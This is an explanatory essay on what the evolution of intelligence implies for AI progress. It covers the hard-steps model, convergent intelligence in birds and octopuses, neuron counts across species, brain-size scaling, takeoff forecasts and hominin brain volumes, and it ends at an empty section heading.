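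The length of training runs could limit the speed of AI-led research. If each run takes three months, an AI researcher can complete only four in a row in a year, however fast it thinks. It would learn much faster from small models. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. On the same hardware, a run that used a thousandth of the computation of a three-month run would take about two hours. The speed of AI-led research will therefore depend partly on how often discoveries made in small models also work in large ones, which developers can measure.

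## How often intelligence evolved, and how many improbable steps it took

Any forecast that treats evolution as a search for intelligence depends on how much luck the search needed. We can't infer this from our own existence, because intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved in their past however unlikely it was (the observation selection effect). Clever animals outside the human lineage and the dates of the largest steps in the history of life are better evidence.

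### Clever animals on other branches

The observation selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it requires, evolved at least once among the observers' own ancestors, but not that similar traits evolved independently in other lineages (convergent evolution). Suppose that getting from the simplest nervous systems to tool use takes luck that occurs on only one planet in a million. Our ancestors must have had that luck, because otherwise we would not exist. But the chance that some other lineage on Earth had it too would still be only about one in a million.

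Shulman and Bostrom list several animals that seem to have evolved intelligence. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate visually. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on patterns of tool use, and deceive other birds that might steal their stored food. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number, and pass the mirror test of self-recognition. One review ranks them with the great apes.

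Each example rules out some of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of a nearly impassable barrier between early nervous systems and crow-like abilities, a 15% chance of one somewhere else, and a 60% chance of none. If crows and octopuses rule out the first barrier, the chance that intelligence is hard to evolve falls from 40% to 20%.

However, all these animals live on the same planet and descend from an ancestor that already had neurons, so comparing them can't show whether intelligence depended on unusual luck with either. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. Some similarly obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses may have made intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom worried more about early neurons than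 about geology, since AI developers don't need to recreate the Earth's geological conditions. Artificial networks can now write essays and computer programs using units much simpler than neurons, so the possibility that neurons were hard to evolve is less worrying for AI than it was in 2012.

Octopus or crow brains may also work in a way that cannot scale to human-level intelligence. Similarly, chess programs beat every human player, but programmers cannot easily adapt them to other tasks.

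These animals also don't show how hard it is to evolve human intelligence from that of a crow or an ape, since only our lineage has done it. The absence of other species like ours is only weak evidence that this step is hard. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and all other hominins are gone. If the first species to develop technology usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where the step is easy.

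The clever land animals may all owe their opportunity to the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Older estimates from fossils suggest that the maximum brain size relative to body size stopped increasing during that age and began to increase again only after the extinction. If dinosaurs had been keeping cleverer animals from evolving, then ravens, elephants and humans all benefited from a disaster severe enough to remove the dinosaurs but not to kill everything else, and they would count as one piece of luck instead of three. Octopuses may be an exception, but soft bodies leave few fossils, so nobody knows when their brains grew.

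This objection matters more for estimates of how common civilisations are than for AI. The extinction removed competitors, but it did not make a good brain easier to design. AI developers choose what to select for, so they do not need a disaster to make intelligence worthwhile.

### The brains of birds and mammals

Crows are independent evidence only if their ancestors evolved the relevant brain circuits separately from ours. In both birds and mammals, the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, does much of the complex processing. Most of the mammalian pallium is the neocortex, a six-layered sheet. Birds have no such sheet, and the neurons in their pallium form clusters instead.

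Bird and mammal brains have similar wiring. In both, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses through a relay called the thalamus, a second group combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Some biologists think the last common ancestor of birds and mammals already had this circuit. Others think the circuits evolved separately, because they grow from different regions of the embryo.

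*Science* published three studies of this question in 2025. In one, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*). To find out when each part of a circuit forms, they injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels newly formed cells. In the chick's main sensory circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops like the chick's. The researchers concluded that complex sensory circuits evolved separately in these groups and came to work in similar ways.

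The other two studies compared the cells themselves. In the preprint of one, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues measured gene activity in almost 92,000 chicken cells and compared it with data from lizards and mice. Nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen activity in other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice. So did some excitatory neurons, which stimulate others, in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Elsewhere in the pallium, the excitatory neurons had changed a great deal. Neurons in two of the chicken's clusters start out different and become more alike late in development, so similar adult neurons do not always have a common origin.

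In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) examined enhancers, stretches of DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. They trained separate neural networks for chickens, mice and humans to recognise cell types from enhancers, then gave the mouse and human networks chicken DNA. The networks matched inhibitory neurons and supporting cells well across species. Excitatory neurons differed more, though one group of them in chickens still resembled neurons from the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. The other two studies also found this resemblance, and Zaremba and colleagues attribute it to common ancestry.

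The studies suggest that birds and mammals inherited many of the same parts but separately evolved complex circuits from them. The case that the circuits evolved separately depends partly on Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' assumption that neurons with a common evolutionary origin must come from the same region of the embryo. Biologists who classify neurons by their role in a circuit do not accept this assumption. Some researchers also worked on more than one of the studies, and all three studies used chickens, which are not known for their intelligence.

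If the conclusion is right, the wiring of a complex forebrain probably did not require extraordinary luck, since it evolved at least twice. The studies cannot show how much luck the parts required, because both lineages inherited them from the same ancestor.

### Carter's argument

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligence is very rare. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated, so it is odd that they take roughly the same time.

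Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet like Earth that stayed habitable indefinitely. That average could fall anywhere across many orders of magnitude, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to Earth's actual habitable lifetime. A much shorter average would make our late arrival very surprising. For example, if intelligence depended on one random event with an average wait of 100 million years, the chance of waiting 4 billion years would be less than one in 10¹⁷.

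That leaves an average time much longer than the planet's lifetime. Most planets like Earth would then never produce intelligence. The few that did would have to do so before becoming uninhabitable, and their observers would often find, as we do, that much of the available time had passed.

### Five locks in an hour

Carter suggested that intelligence requires one or more hard steps, innovations whose expected waiting time exceeds a planet's habitable period. In 1998, Robin Hanson explained how such steps would look to the survivors, using an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to pick five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, the five actual times might be about 0.009, 0.08, 1.1, 16 and 200 hours, and you could easily match each time to its lock.

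Now suppose everyone has only one hour, and you hear only about people who open all five locks. One successful person's times, from shortest to longest, might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest times are probably for the two easiest locks, but you cannot tell which of the other three is for the lock that takes 100 hours on average. Even if that lock took a million hours on average, successful people would still tend to open it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

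This happens because a very hard lock is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Its difficulty greatly affects how many people succeed, but hardly affects when the successful ones open it. If *n* hard steps must happen in order within a period *L*, and their average waiting times are *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the chance that all of them happen is about

*Lⁿ* / (*n*! × *b*₁ × … × *b*ₙ).

If people have an hour to open two locks that take 10 and 100 hours on average, about one in 2,000 succeeds. If the second lock takes a million hours, only about one in 20 million does, but the times of those who succeed look much the same as before. In successful cases, the steps fall like *n* random points within the period and divide it into *n* + 1 stretches, the last of which is the time left after the final step. The stretches have the same average length, although they can differ a lot in any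 one case.

The time left therefore helps to limit estimates of the number of hard steps. Suppose Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will support complex life for another billion years, a total of 5.2 billion. If intelligence appears as soon as the last hard step is complete, the formula gives the following results.

| Number of hard steps | Average time left | Chance that at least a billion years are left |
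|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 billion years | 81% |
| 4 | 1 billion years | 43% |
| 7 | 650 million years | 22% |
| 12 | 400 million years | 8% |
| 100 | 51 million years | 1 in 2 billion |

Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps, because he expected Earth to remain habitable for several billion more years. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that later estimates, which assume about a billion more habitable years, range from about four to six steps, and that as many as 12 would be consistent with the evidence. Hundreds of hard steps would not be consistent with it. Shulman and Bostrom infer that extraordinary luck cannot have sped up every stage of our ancestors' brain evolution.

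### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom also conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If there were five hard steps and the last fell in this period, the other four would be scattered over about 4.2 billion years. The chance that any of those four also fell within the last 6 million years would be about 0.6%.

The model does not make a single recent hard step unlikely. If everything after the last hard step was easy, observers would appear soon after it, so it should often be in their recent past. If later evolution took a long time, the last hard step could be hundreds of millions of years old.

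AI developers who had matched a chimpanzee's brain would therefore probably not face a long series of extremely improbable innovations before reaching human level, though they might still face one. Carter suggested a final breakthrough in the brain as a possible hard step. If he was right, one rare innovation had very large effects, which would fit Yudkowsky's idea of a threshold. Otherwise, ordinary selection was enough to turn an ape into a human.

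Language may have been one of the improbable steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that human language depends on combining words into phrases and phrases into longer phrases. If this ability required several genetic changes that were useless individually, it might almost never evolve. Other researchers think language evolved gradually because each improvement was useful. But even if language was an improbable step, AI developers have not had to repeat it, because language models learn from human text.

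The limit on the number of hard steps doesn't show that intelligence evolves often. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most are of a kind that can never support human-level intelligence, and whichever kind appears first prevents the others from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but its timing on the planets where it did evolve wouldn't show this. AI developers could also get stuck with a bad design, but they can abandon it more easily than evolution can.

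*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo earlier steps. Intelligence is then more likely to evolve on planets where the steps follow one another quickly, so there may also have been more hard steps than the original model implies. Shulman and Bostrom expect this effect to be fairly small at plausible rates of catastrophe.

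### Improbable steps or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a calculation. They chose several major transitions and estimated how long each would take on average, rather than estimating the number of hard steps. In one version, they used dates of 4.2 billion years ago for Earth becoming habitable, 3.8 billion for the origin of life, 1.8 billion for complex cells and 1.2 billion for sexual reproduction, with intelligence arriving only recently. Before considering these dates, they assumed that each transition's average waiting time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition occurred.

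| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before considering the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

On these figures, we are probably alone in the observable universe. However, the result depends heavily on the longest average wait the researchers allowed, because the dates are strong evidence against very short waits but can't distinguish long waits from absurdly long ones. If that limit were 10 billion years instead of 10¹⁹ years, there would be a 50% probability that more than one planet in 100 produces intelligence in time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unreasonable, but that is a judgement about biology, not an inference from the dates. They also acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption would undermine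 their conclusion.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. Carter had found it hard to explain why intelligence would arrive late if it evolves easily. The paper suggests that it arrived late because the air contained too little oxygen for most of Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen to rise, although they needed much less of it.

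Mills and colleagues also doubt that something must be improbable because it happened only once. The first group to evolve an ability may take all the available resources or change the environment so that nothing similar can evolve again. Other groups may also have evolved the same ability and died out without leaving a trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that a small group of amoebae had acquired similar structures in the same way about 100 million years ago. If those amoebae had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that it had happened twice. Human-like intelligence might similarly have evolved in several hominin species, of which only ours survives.

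Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that the five steps researchers most often propose are spaced fairly evenly, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Hanson, in his reply *Life Without Hard Steps?*, agrees that any one of these steps might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for the delays to be similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left. He adds that if none of life's steps so far was improbable, the apparent absence of alien civilisations needs another explanation.

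Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen explanation by assuming that the last two transitions could not happen until there was enough oxygen. Short waits became more plausible, but the probability that fewer than one planet in 10¹² produces intelligence was still more than 60%. Much of that probability again comes from their initial assumptions, which allowed very long waits.

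Most of this dispute concerns cells and the atmosphere, which AI developers do not have to recreate. The oxygen explanation is more useful for what it implies about the later stages. If human-like life became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another billion years, intelligence appeared in the first 29% of that period. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, it would appear that early on 29% if it required one hard step, 8% if it required two and 2% if it required three. So if oxygen explains why intelligence took so long, there were probably no more than one or two hard steps between the early land animals and humans.

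## How closely ability follows brain size across species

Crows, elephants and apes may each have become clever by evolving enough neurons. If ability depends mainly on the number of neurons, forecasters can guess from the size of an artificial network which animal it should match in ability.

### Animals as a scale for AI

Paul Christiano sketched such a scale in a 2018 interview. He suggested that each tenfold increase in computation moves up roughly one step, in the order insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. People see little difference between an insect and a lizard but a huge one between an ape and a human, so he thought they would underestimate AI until it was far up the scale. He imagined companies rushing to deploy crow-level AI about a year before AI took over science. He warned that the scale was only a rough aid to intuition.

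Neuron counts fit the scale well overall. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, a difference of almost six orders of magnitude over six steps. The individual steps are much less regular. A rook, a relative of the crow, has seven or eight times as many neurons as a rat, and a chimpanzee has about 19 times as many as a rook. A human has only three times as many as a chimpanzee, which is about half a step.

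The scale shows what natural selection achieved with brains of each size, but engineers might achieve more. Christiano pointed out that a program can beat every human at chess using less computation than an insect's brain. He thought a network the size of a crow's brain might do much better science than people if its designers built it for that purpose.

Scott Alexander drew a similar lesson from animals in *Neurons And Intelligence* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), suggesting that if AI ever works the way animal brains do, its abilities should grow roughly in proportion to computing power. But ability has no agreed unit. A chimpanzee has a third of a person's intelligence if ability is proportional to the number of neurons, but is half a step below us if ability rises by one step with each tenfold increase in neurons. Neuron counts alone can't show which description is better.

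Other comparisons match AI models with parts of the human brain. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates that the two main language areas contain 400 to 700 million neurons and treats each neuron as equivalent to about 1,000 parameters. That gives 400 to 700 billion parameters, about the size of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion. The result depends on how many parameters each neuron counts for. The human cortex has more than 6,000 synapses per neuron, so counting one parameter per synapse would raise the estimate to at least 2.5 trillion.

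Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, built for Open Philanthropy, uses brain size more formally. One of its inputs is the gap in effective compute between training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training one that can do all of them. Davidson's evidence from brain size suggests a gap of about 100 times, and his comparison of successive language models suggests about 100,000 times. He settled on 10,000. He estimates that, without help from AI, developers would take about eight years to cross a gap of 10,000 and two or three to cross a gap of 100.

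### Counting neurons in brain soup

Most of the neuron counts in these comparisons come from a method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed in the early 2000s. Until then, researchers cut brains into thin slices and counted cells under a microscope, which was slow and often gave uncertain totals. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes how she hardened the tissue with formaldehyde and mashed it in detergent. This destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and each neuron has exactly one nucleus.

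She then stirred the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread and stained their DNA so that they glowed. She counted the nuclei in a small drop and used that count to calculate the number in the full volume. A second stain, which sticks to a protein found in neurons, showed what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. A capybara's brain is 190 times as large as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons. At that rate, doubling the size of a rodent's brain adds about 50% more neurons; Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?* puts the increase at 60%. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. In primates, the number of neurons grows almost in proportion to brain size. An owl monkey's brain is twice as large as a marmoset's and has twice as many neurons. A human brain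 weighs 190 times as much as a marmoset's and has 134 times as many.

Wiring explains part of the difference. An agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue that carries long-distance connections. A capuchin monkey also has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. Jon Kaas, a neuroscientist who works with Herculano-Houzel, thinks primates save space because only a small minority of their neurons communicate over long distances, while the rest communicate mostly with their neighbours.

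The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates pack their neurons more tightly than other mammals, but wants more data before he believes that they also add neurons faster as their brains grow. That second difference looks smaller when primates are compared with other mammals as a whole than with rodents alone. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) report that brain mass scales as the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.13 in primates and 1.29 in other mammals. On those figures, doubling brain mass increases the number of neurons by about 85% in primates and 71% in other mammals.

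*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. This supports the view that humans have scaled-up primate brains. But counting nuclei in a liquid can't show how the neurons were connected, and larger primate brains also differ in other ways. According to Kaas, the cortex has about 100 specialised areas in a galago and about 360 in a human, whereas rodents of every size have about 40. Because larger primates have both more neurons and more specialised areas, comparisons between species can't easily separate the effects of the two.

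### The elephant and the whale

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Researchers who think neuron number explains intelligence usually answer that only the cerebral cortex should count. About 98% of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which helps control movement.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
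| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | About 250 billion | 5 to 6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Counting only the cortex puts the animals in roughly the order most people would expect. An independent reason to focus on the cortex is that it does much of the object recognition and planning. However, the cerebellum also seems to contribute to human thinking. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who had started with the whole brain would have had to explain why elephants are not cleverer than people.

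Studies that counted cells in slices gave the pilot whale more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human figure, and the minke whale 12.8 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, tested the minke whale figure by dissolving half of one animal's brain. They counted the neurons in all 148 blocks of cortex from that half and doubled the total to get 3.2 billion. This is a quarter of the earlier estimate and about what they expected for a hoofed mammal with a brain that size. Their earlier work predicts only about 3 billion for the pilot whale as well.

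The new count removes much of the difficulty, but it comes from one animal and from the research group whose theory the old counts had cast doubt on. Nobody has yet repeated the count in a pilot whale, which belongs to the other main branch of whales. The size of the gap between the old and new counts also needs explaining, since *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* reports that the two methods usually give similar results. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies sampled too little tissue.

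### How certain is 86 billion?

The human figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its frequent use suggests. It comes from the brains of four men, which had between 79 and 95 billion neurons (Goriely 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found between 62 and 72 billion, with an interval for the average of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

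This uncertainty hardly matters on Christiano's scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Across the range of human counts, a person has between two and three and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, which is less than one step.

Differences between people are harder to reconcile with the theory. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others. That difference is almost as large as the one between the average human and a chimpanzee, yet no healthy adult is anywhere near as limited as a chimpanzee in language or technology. Counting errors may account for some of the variation, but if most of it is real, the number of cortical neurons can't be all that separates humans from chimpanzees.

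### Which measure predicts performance

For most of the last century, researchers thought large animals needed large brains mainly to run large bodies. They therefore compared species by encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score above 7, but the measure ranks some other animals oddly. For example, squirrel monkeys score about 2.3, roughly the same as chimpanzees.

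Robert Deaner and colleagues compared how well different primates did in laboratory tests. In 2006 they found that the same groups tended to do well whatever the task, with great apes at the top. In 2007 they reported that total brain size predicted these rankings better than measures that correct for body size. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) reviews this and later research and reaches the same conclusion about primates.

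In 2014, Evan MacLean and many collaborators extended the comparison beyond primates by testing self-control in 36 species, including 23 primates and seven birds. In one test, the animal had to reach around a transparent barrier to get food instead of grabbing straight at the food. Total brain volume was the best predictor of success, though the results varied a lot. Chimpanzees and gorillas did far better than squirrel monkeys, whose brains are 15 to 20 times smaller.

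Some birds did better than their brain size would suggest. Eurasian jays have brains smaller than a walnut, but they outperformed some primates with brains five times as large. When Herculano-Houzel reanalysed the scores in 2017, she found that the number of neurons in the cortex (or, in birds, the pallium) predicted self-control about as well as brain volume did and explained the birds' success. The jay has nearly 530 million neurons in its pallium. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues showed in 2016 that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have unusually small neurons packed very close together, probably because a heavy brain makes flying harder.

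AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared birds and primates more directly. The researchers chose a macaw and a squirrel monkey, with just over 3 billion neurons each, and a grey parrot and an owl monkey, with about half as many. They collected reports of the animals' behaviour in the wild, removed details that would identify them as birds or monkeys, and asked 83 people to judge how intelligent the behaviour was. The raters judged the two animals with more neurons more intelligent overall, mainly because those animals used tools. They did not rate either birds or primates higher as a group.

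This is some evidence that quite different brain designs can work about equally well. But it rests on four kinds of animal, and people who read descriptions of behaviour may be poor judges of intelligence. The comparison may also have favoured the birds, because AI Impacts matched the animals on total neurons, and birds have most of theirs in the forebrain while mammals have most of theirs in the cerebellum. If only the forebrain counts, the monkeys did as well as the birds despite having fewer relevant neurons.

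### What the tests measure

No test works equally well for a parrot, an elephant and a whale. Species differ in their senses, bodies and temperaments, so an animal may fail because it cannot handle the equipment or does not want the reward. Even for primates, researchers often have to combine studies that used different procedures.

Observing wild animals avoids some of these problems. Simon Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of tool use, social learning, deception, new behaviours and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. A later analysis found much the same pattern after allowing for research effort, since scientists may report more clever behaviour in the species they watch most. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues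 give the correlation between these scores and Deaner's laboratory rankings as 0.48, while AI Impacts give 0.7.

Correlations across species can also mislead because related animals resemble one another in many ways. Great apes have large brains, large bodies, long childhoods and high scores, and they inherited much of this from the same ancestors. Ten related species are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence. In one study of how flexibly 12 groups of primates could change a learned habit, performance correlated at 0.83 with braincase size and 0.87 with body size. Some trait of large primates other than brain size or body weight could explain part of their success.

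Other physical differences matter besides the number of neurons. Slate Star Codex quotes a review by the biologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who got the best fit to mammal intelligence by combining the number of cortical neurons with how closely packed they are and how fast signals travel between them. Elephants and whales have widely spaced neurons and slow connections.

### Larger brains among people

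Large brain-scanning studies generally find a correlation of about 0.2 between brain volume and scores on reasoning tests, so differences in volume account for about 4% of the variation in scores. Comparisons within families suggest that brain size has some causal effect. But the genetic correlation between size and scores is only about 0.4, so most genetic influences on scores work through something other than overall size.

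Davidson uses brain size to estimate how much more training compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. He assumes that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, so he gets about 120 extra points, which he thinks would be enough to close the gap. A network ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, because developers also train larger networks on more data. He calls the extrapolation heroic.

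The assumption of 5 points is uncertain. Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average, and IQ has one of 15 points, so a correlation of 0.2 implies that a 10% larger brain goes with only 3 extra points. At that rate, 120 points would require a brain about 45 times as large and about 2,000 times as much training compute. Short tests measure ability imperfectly, which lowers the measured correlation, so the true effect may be closer to Davidson's figure. Still, using 3 points instead of 5 could move his brain-size estimate more than halfway, in orders of magnitude, towards the 10,000 he finally chose.

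The relation between brain size and IQ among people is also weak evidence about brains far outside the human range. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and Davidson's rule would put the elephant nearly 60 IQ points above the average human. The rule fails for elephants because their brains differ from ours in much more than size. A human brain ten times its present size would also differ in other ways, since it would need longer connections, more energy and perhaps a longer childhood. IQ is also a ranking among people, so a score of 220 has no clear meaning.

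It is also uncertain whether people with larger brains have more neurons. Goriely examined data on five women, in which the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion, but five brains are too few to establish a pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* notes that nobody seems to have tested whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, perhaps because counting them requires dissolving the brain.

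### Making a network larger

AI developers can run the experiment that biologists can't. They can train several networks of the same design, change only the size or the amount of data, and see what happens. In language models, loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute increases. A common approximation is

*L* = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*),

where *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers fit to their results. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining avoidable loss.

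Some abilities can appear much more suddenly than loss falls. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step.

| Training compute | Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 78% |

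Steady improvement would look like almost no progress followed by a rapid rise to someone who recorded only finished jobs. Tests of animals can give the same impression, because an animal that nearly works out how to use a tool may get no food.

Brains and artificial networks both tend to do better with more units over several orders of magnitude, though it takes a large proportional increase to make a clear difference. AI Impacts found that laboratory tests could usually tell two primate species apart reliably only when one had about twice as many neurons as the other. But comparing species probably exaggerates the effect of size alone, because large brains use a lot of energy and so are found mostly in species that had a good use for them. AI developers, by contrast, can enlarge any network and find out whether it helps.

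The two relations also measure different inputs. A count of neurons corresponds most closely to the size of a network, while training compute also depends on the amount of data. Developers can choose the combination of size and data that gives the lowest loss for their budget. Brains evolved under additional limits on energy use, head size at birth and the length of childhood, so we have no reason to expect them to follow the curve for language models. People learn language from several orders of magnitude fewer words than language models do, which suggests the two get very different results from the same amount of experience.

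These differences affect forecasts of how long AI will take to pass through the range of human ability. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) argued that this range is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee, so a forecast that gives AI ten years to cross each is suspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* estimates from brain size and neuron number that the most and least able people differ by less than a factor of ten in compute. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* uses AI test results instead, and estimates a factor of close to 100 between people 45 IQ points below average and people 45 points above.

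If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, AI would cross the human range in less than a year on the estimate from brains and in about two years on the estimate from AI tests. But it would cross the range at different times on different tasks. Davidson found that language models seemed likely to need about 10,000 times as much compute to master some benchmarks as to master others, and at the same growth rate, effective compute would take nearly four years to increase that much.

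## What changed in the brains of human ancestors

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but size may not be the only important difference. Since the two lineages split, hominins might have gained more of the same tissue, a new way of processing information, or many small improvements. More tissue would suggest that AI could make a similar leap by growing larger, while a new way of processing information would suggest that AI could do so after a discovery. If the difference took thousands of small changes, AI is more likely to advance through many modest improvements, although the last few could have large effects if they work only with the others in place.

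In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the human brain has no special module for engineering that would explain the Moon landings. Biologists have searched fossil skulls, genes and brain tissue for the changes that made such achievements possible.

### The size of hominin brains

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average volumes for most known hominins. Chimpanzees average 405 millilitres.

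| Species | Roughly when it lived | Average brain volume | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.6 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.8 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
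| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years ago | 512 ml | 2 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* (Ice Age) | Before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* (living) | Today | 1,330 ml | Over 500 |

Hominin brains stayed close to ape size for more than half the time since the split from chimpanzees. The average *Australopithecus afarensis* brain was only a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. Most of the growth came in the last two million years or so.

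Larger brains and new abilities did not always arrive together. Tattersall and colleagues date the first stone tools to before about 2.8 million years ago and attribute them to australopiths, whose brains did not grow noticeably afterwards. *Homo naledi* had a brain only slightly larger than an australopith's, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the species lived at the same time as Neanderthals and perhaps early members of our species. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain but apparently made sophisticated tools. These species show that small-brained hominins could survive for a very long time, but not that a small brain would have been enough for science or farming.

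Neanderthals are a better test of whether brain size alone was enough. Their brains were at least as large as those of living people, but they left much less evidence of art and complex technology. Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to Neanderthals' abilities rather than their small, scattered populations.

Tattersall and colleagues think modern thought began when people whose brains were already capable of it invented language. They cite the fall in average brain size since the Ice Age, about 11%, as a sign that modern thinking departed from the long trend towards larger brains. But the Ice Age average comes from only 29 skulls, whose range of brain sizes overlaps almost completely with that of living people, and brains may have shrunk partly because bodies did. A fall in size also can't show that the brain began to work differently.

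### Steady growth or bursts

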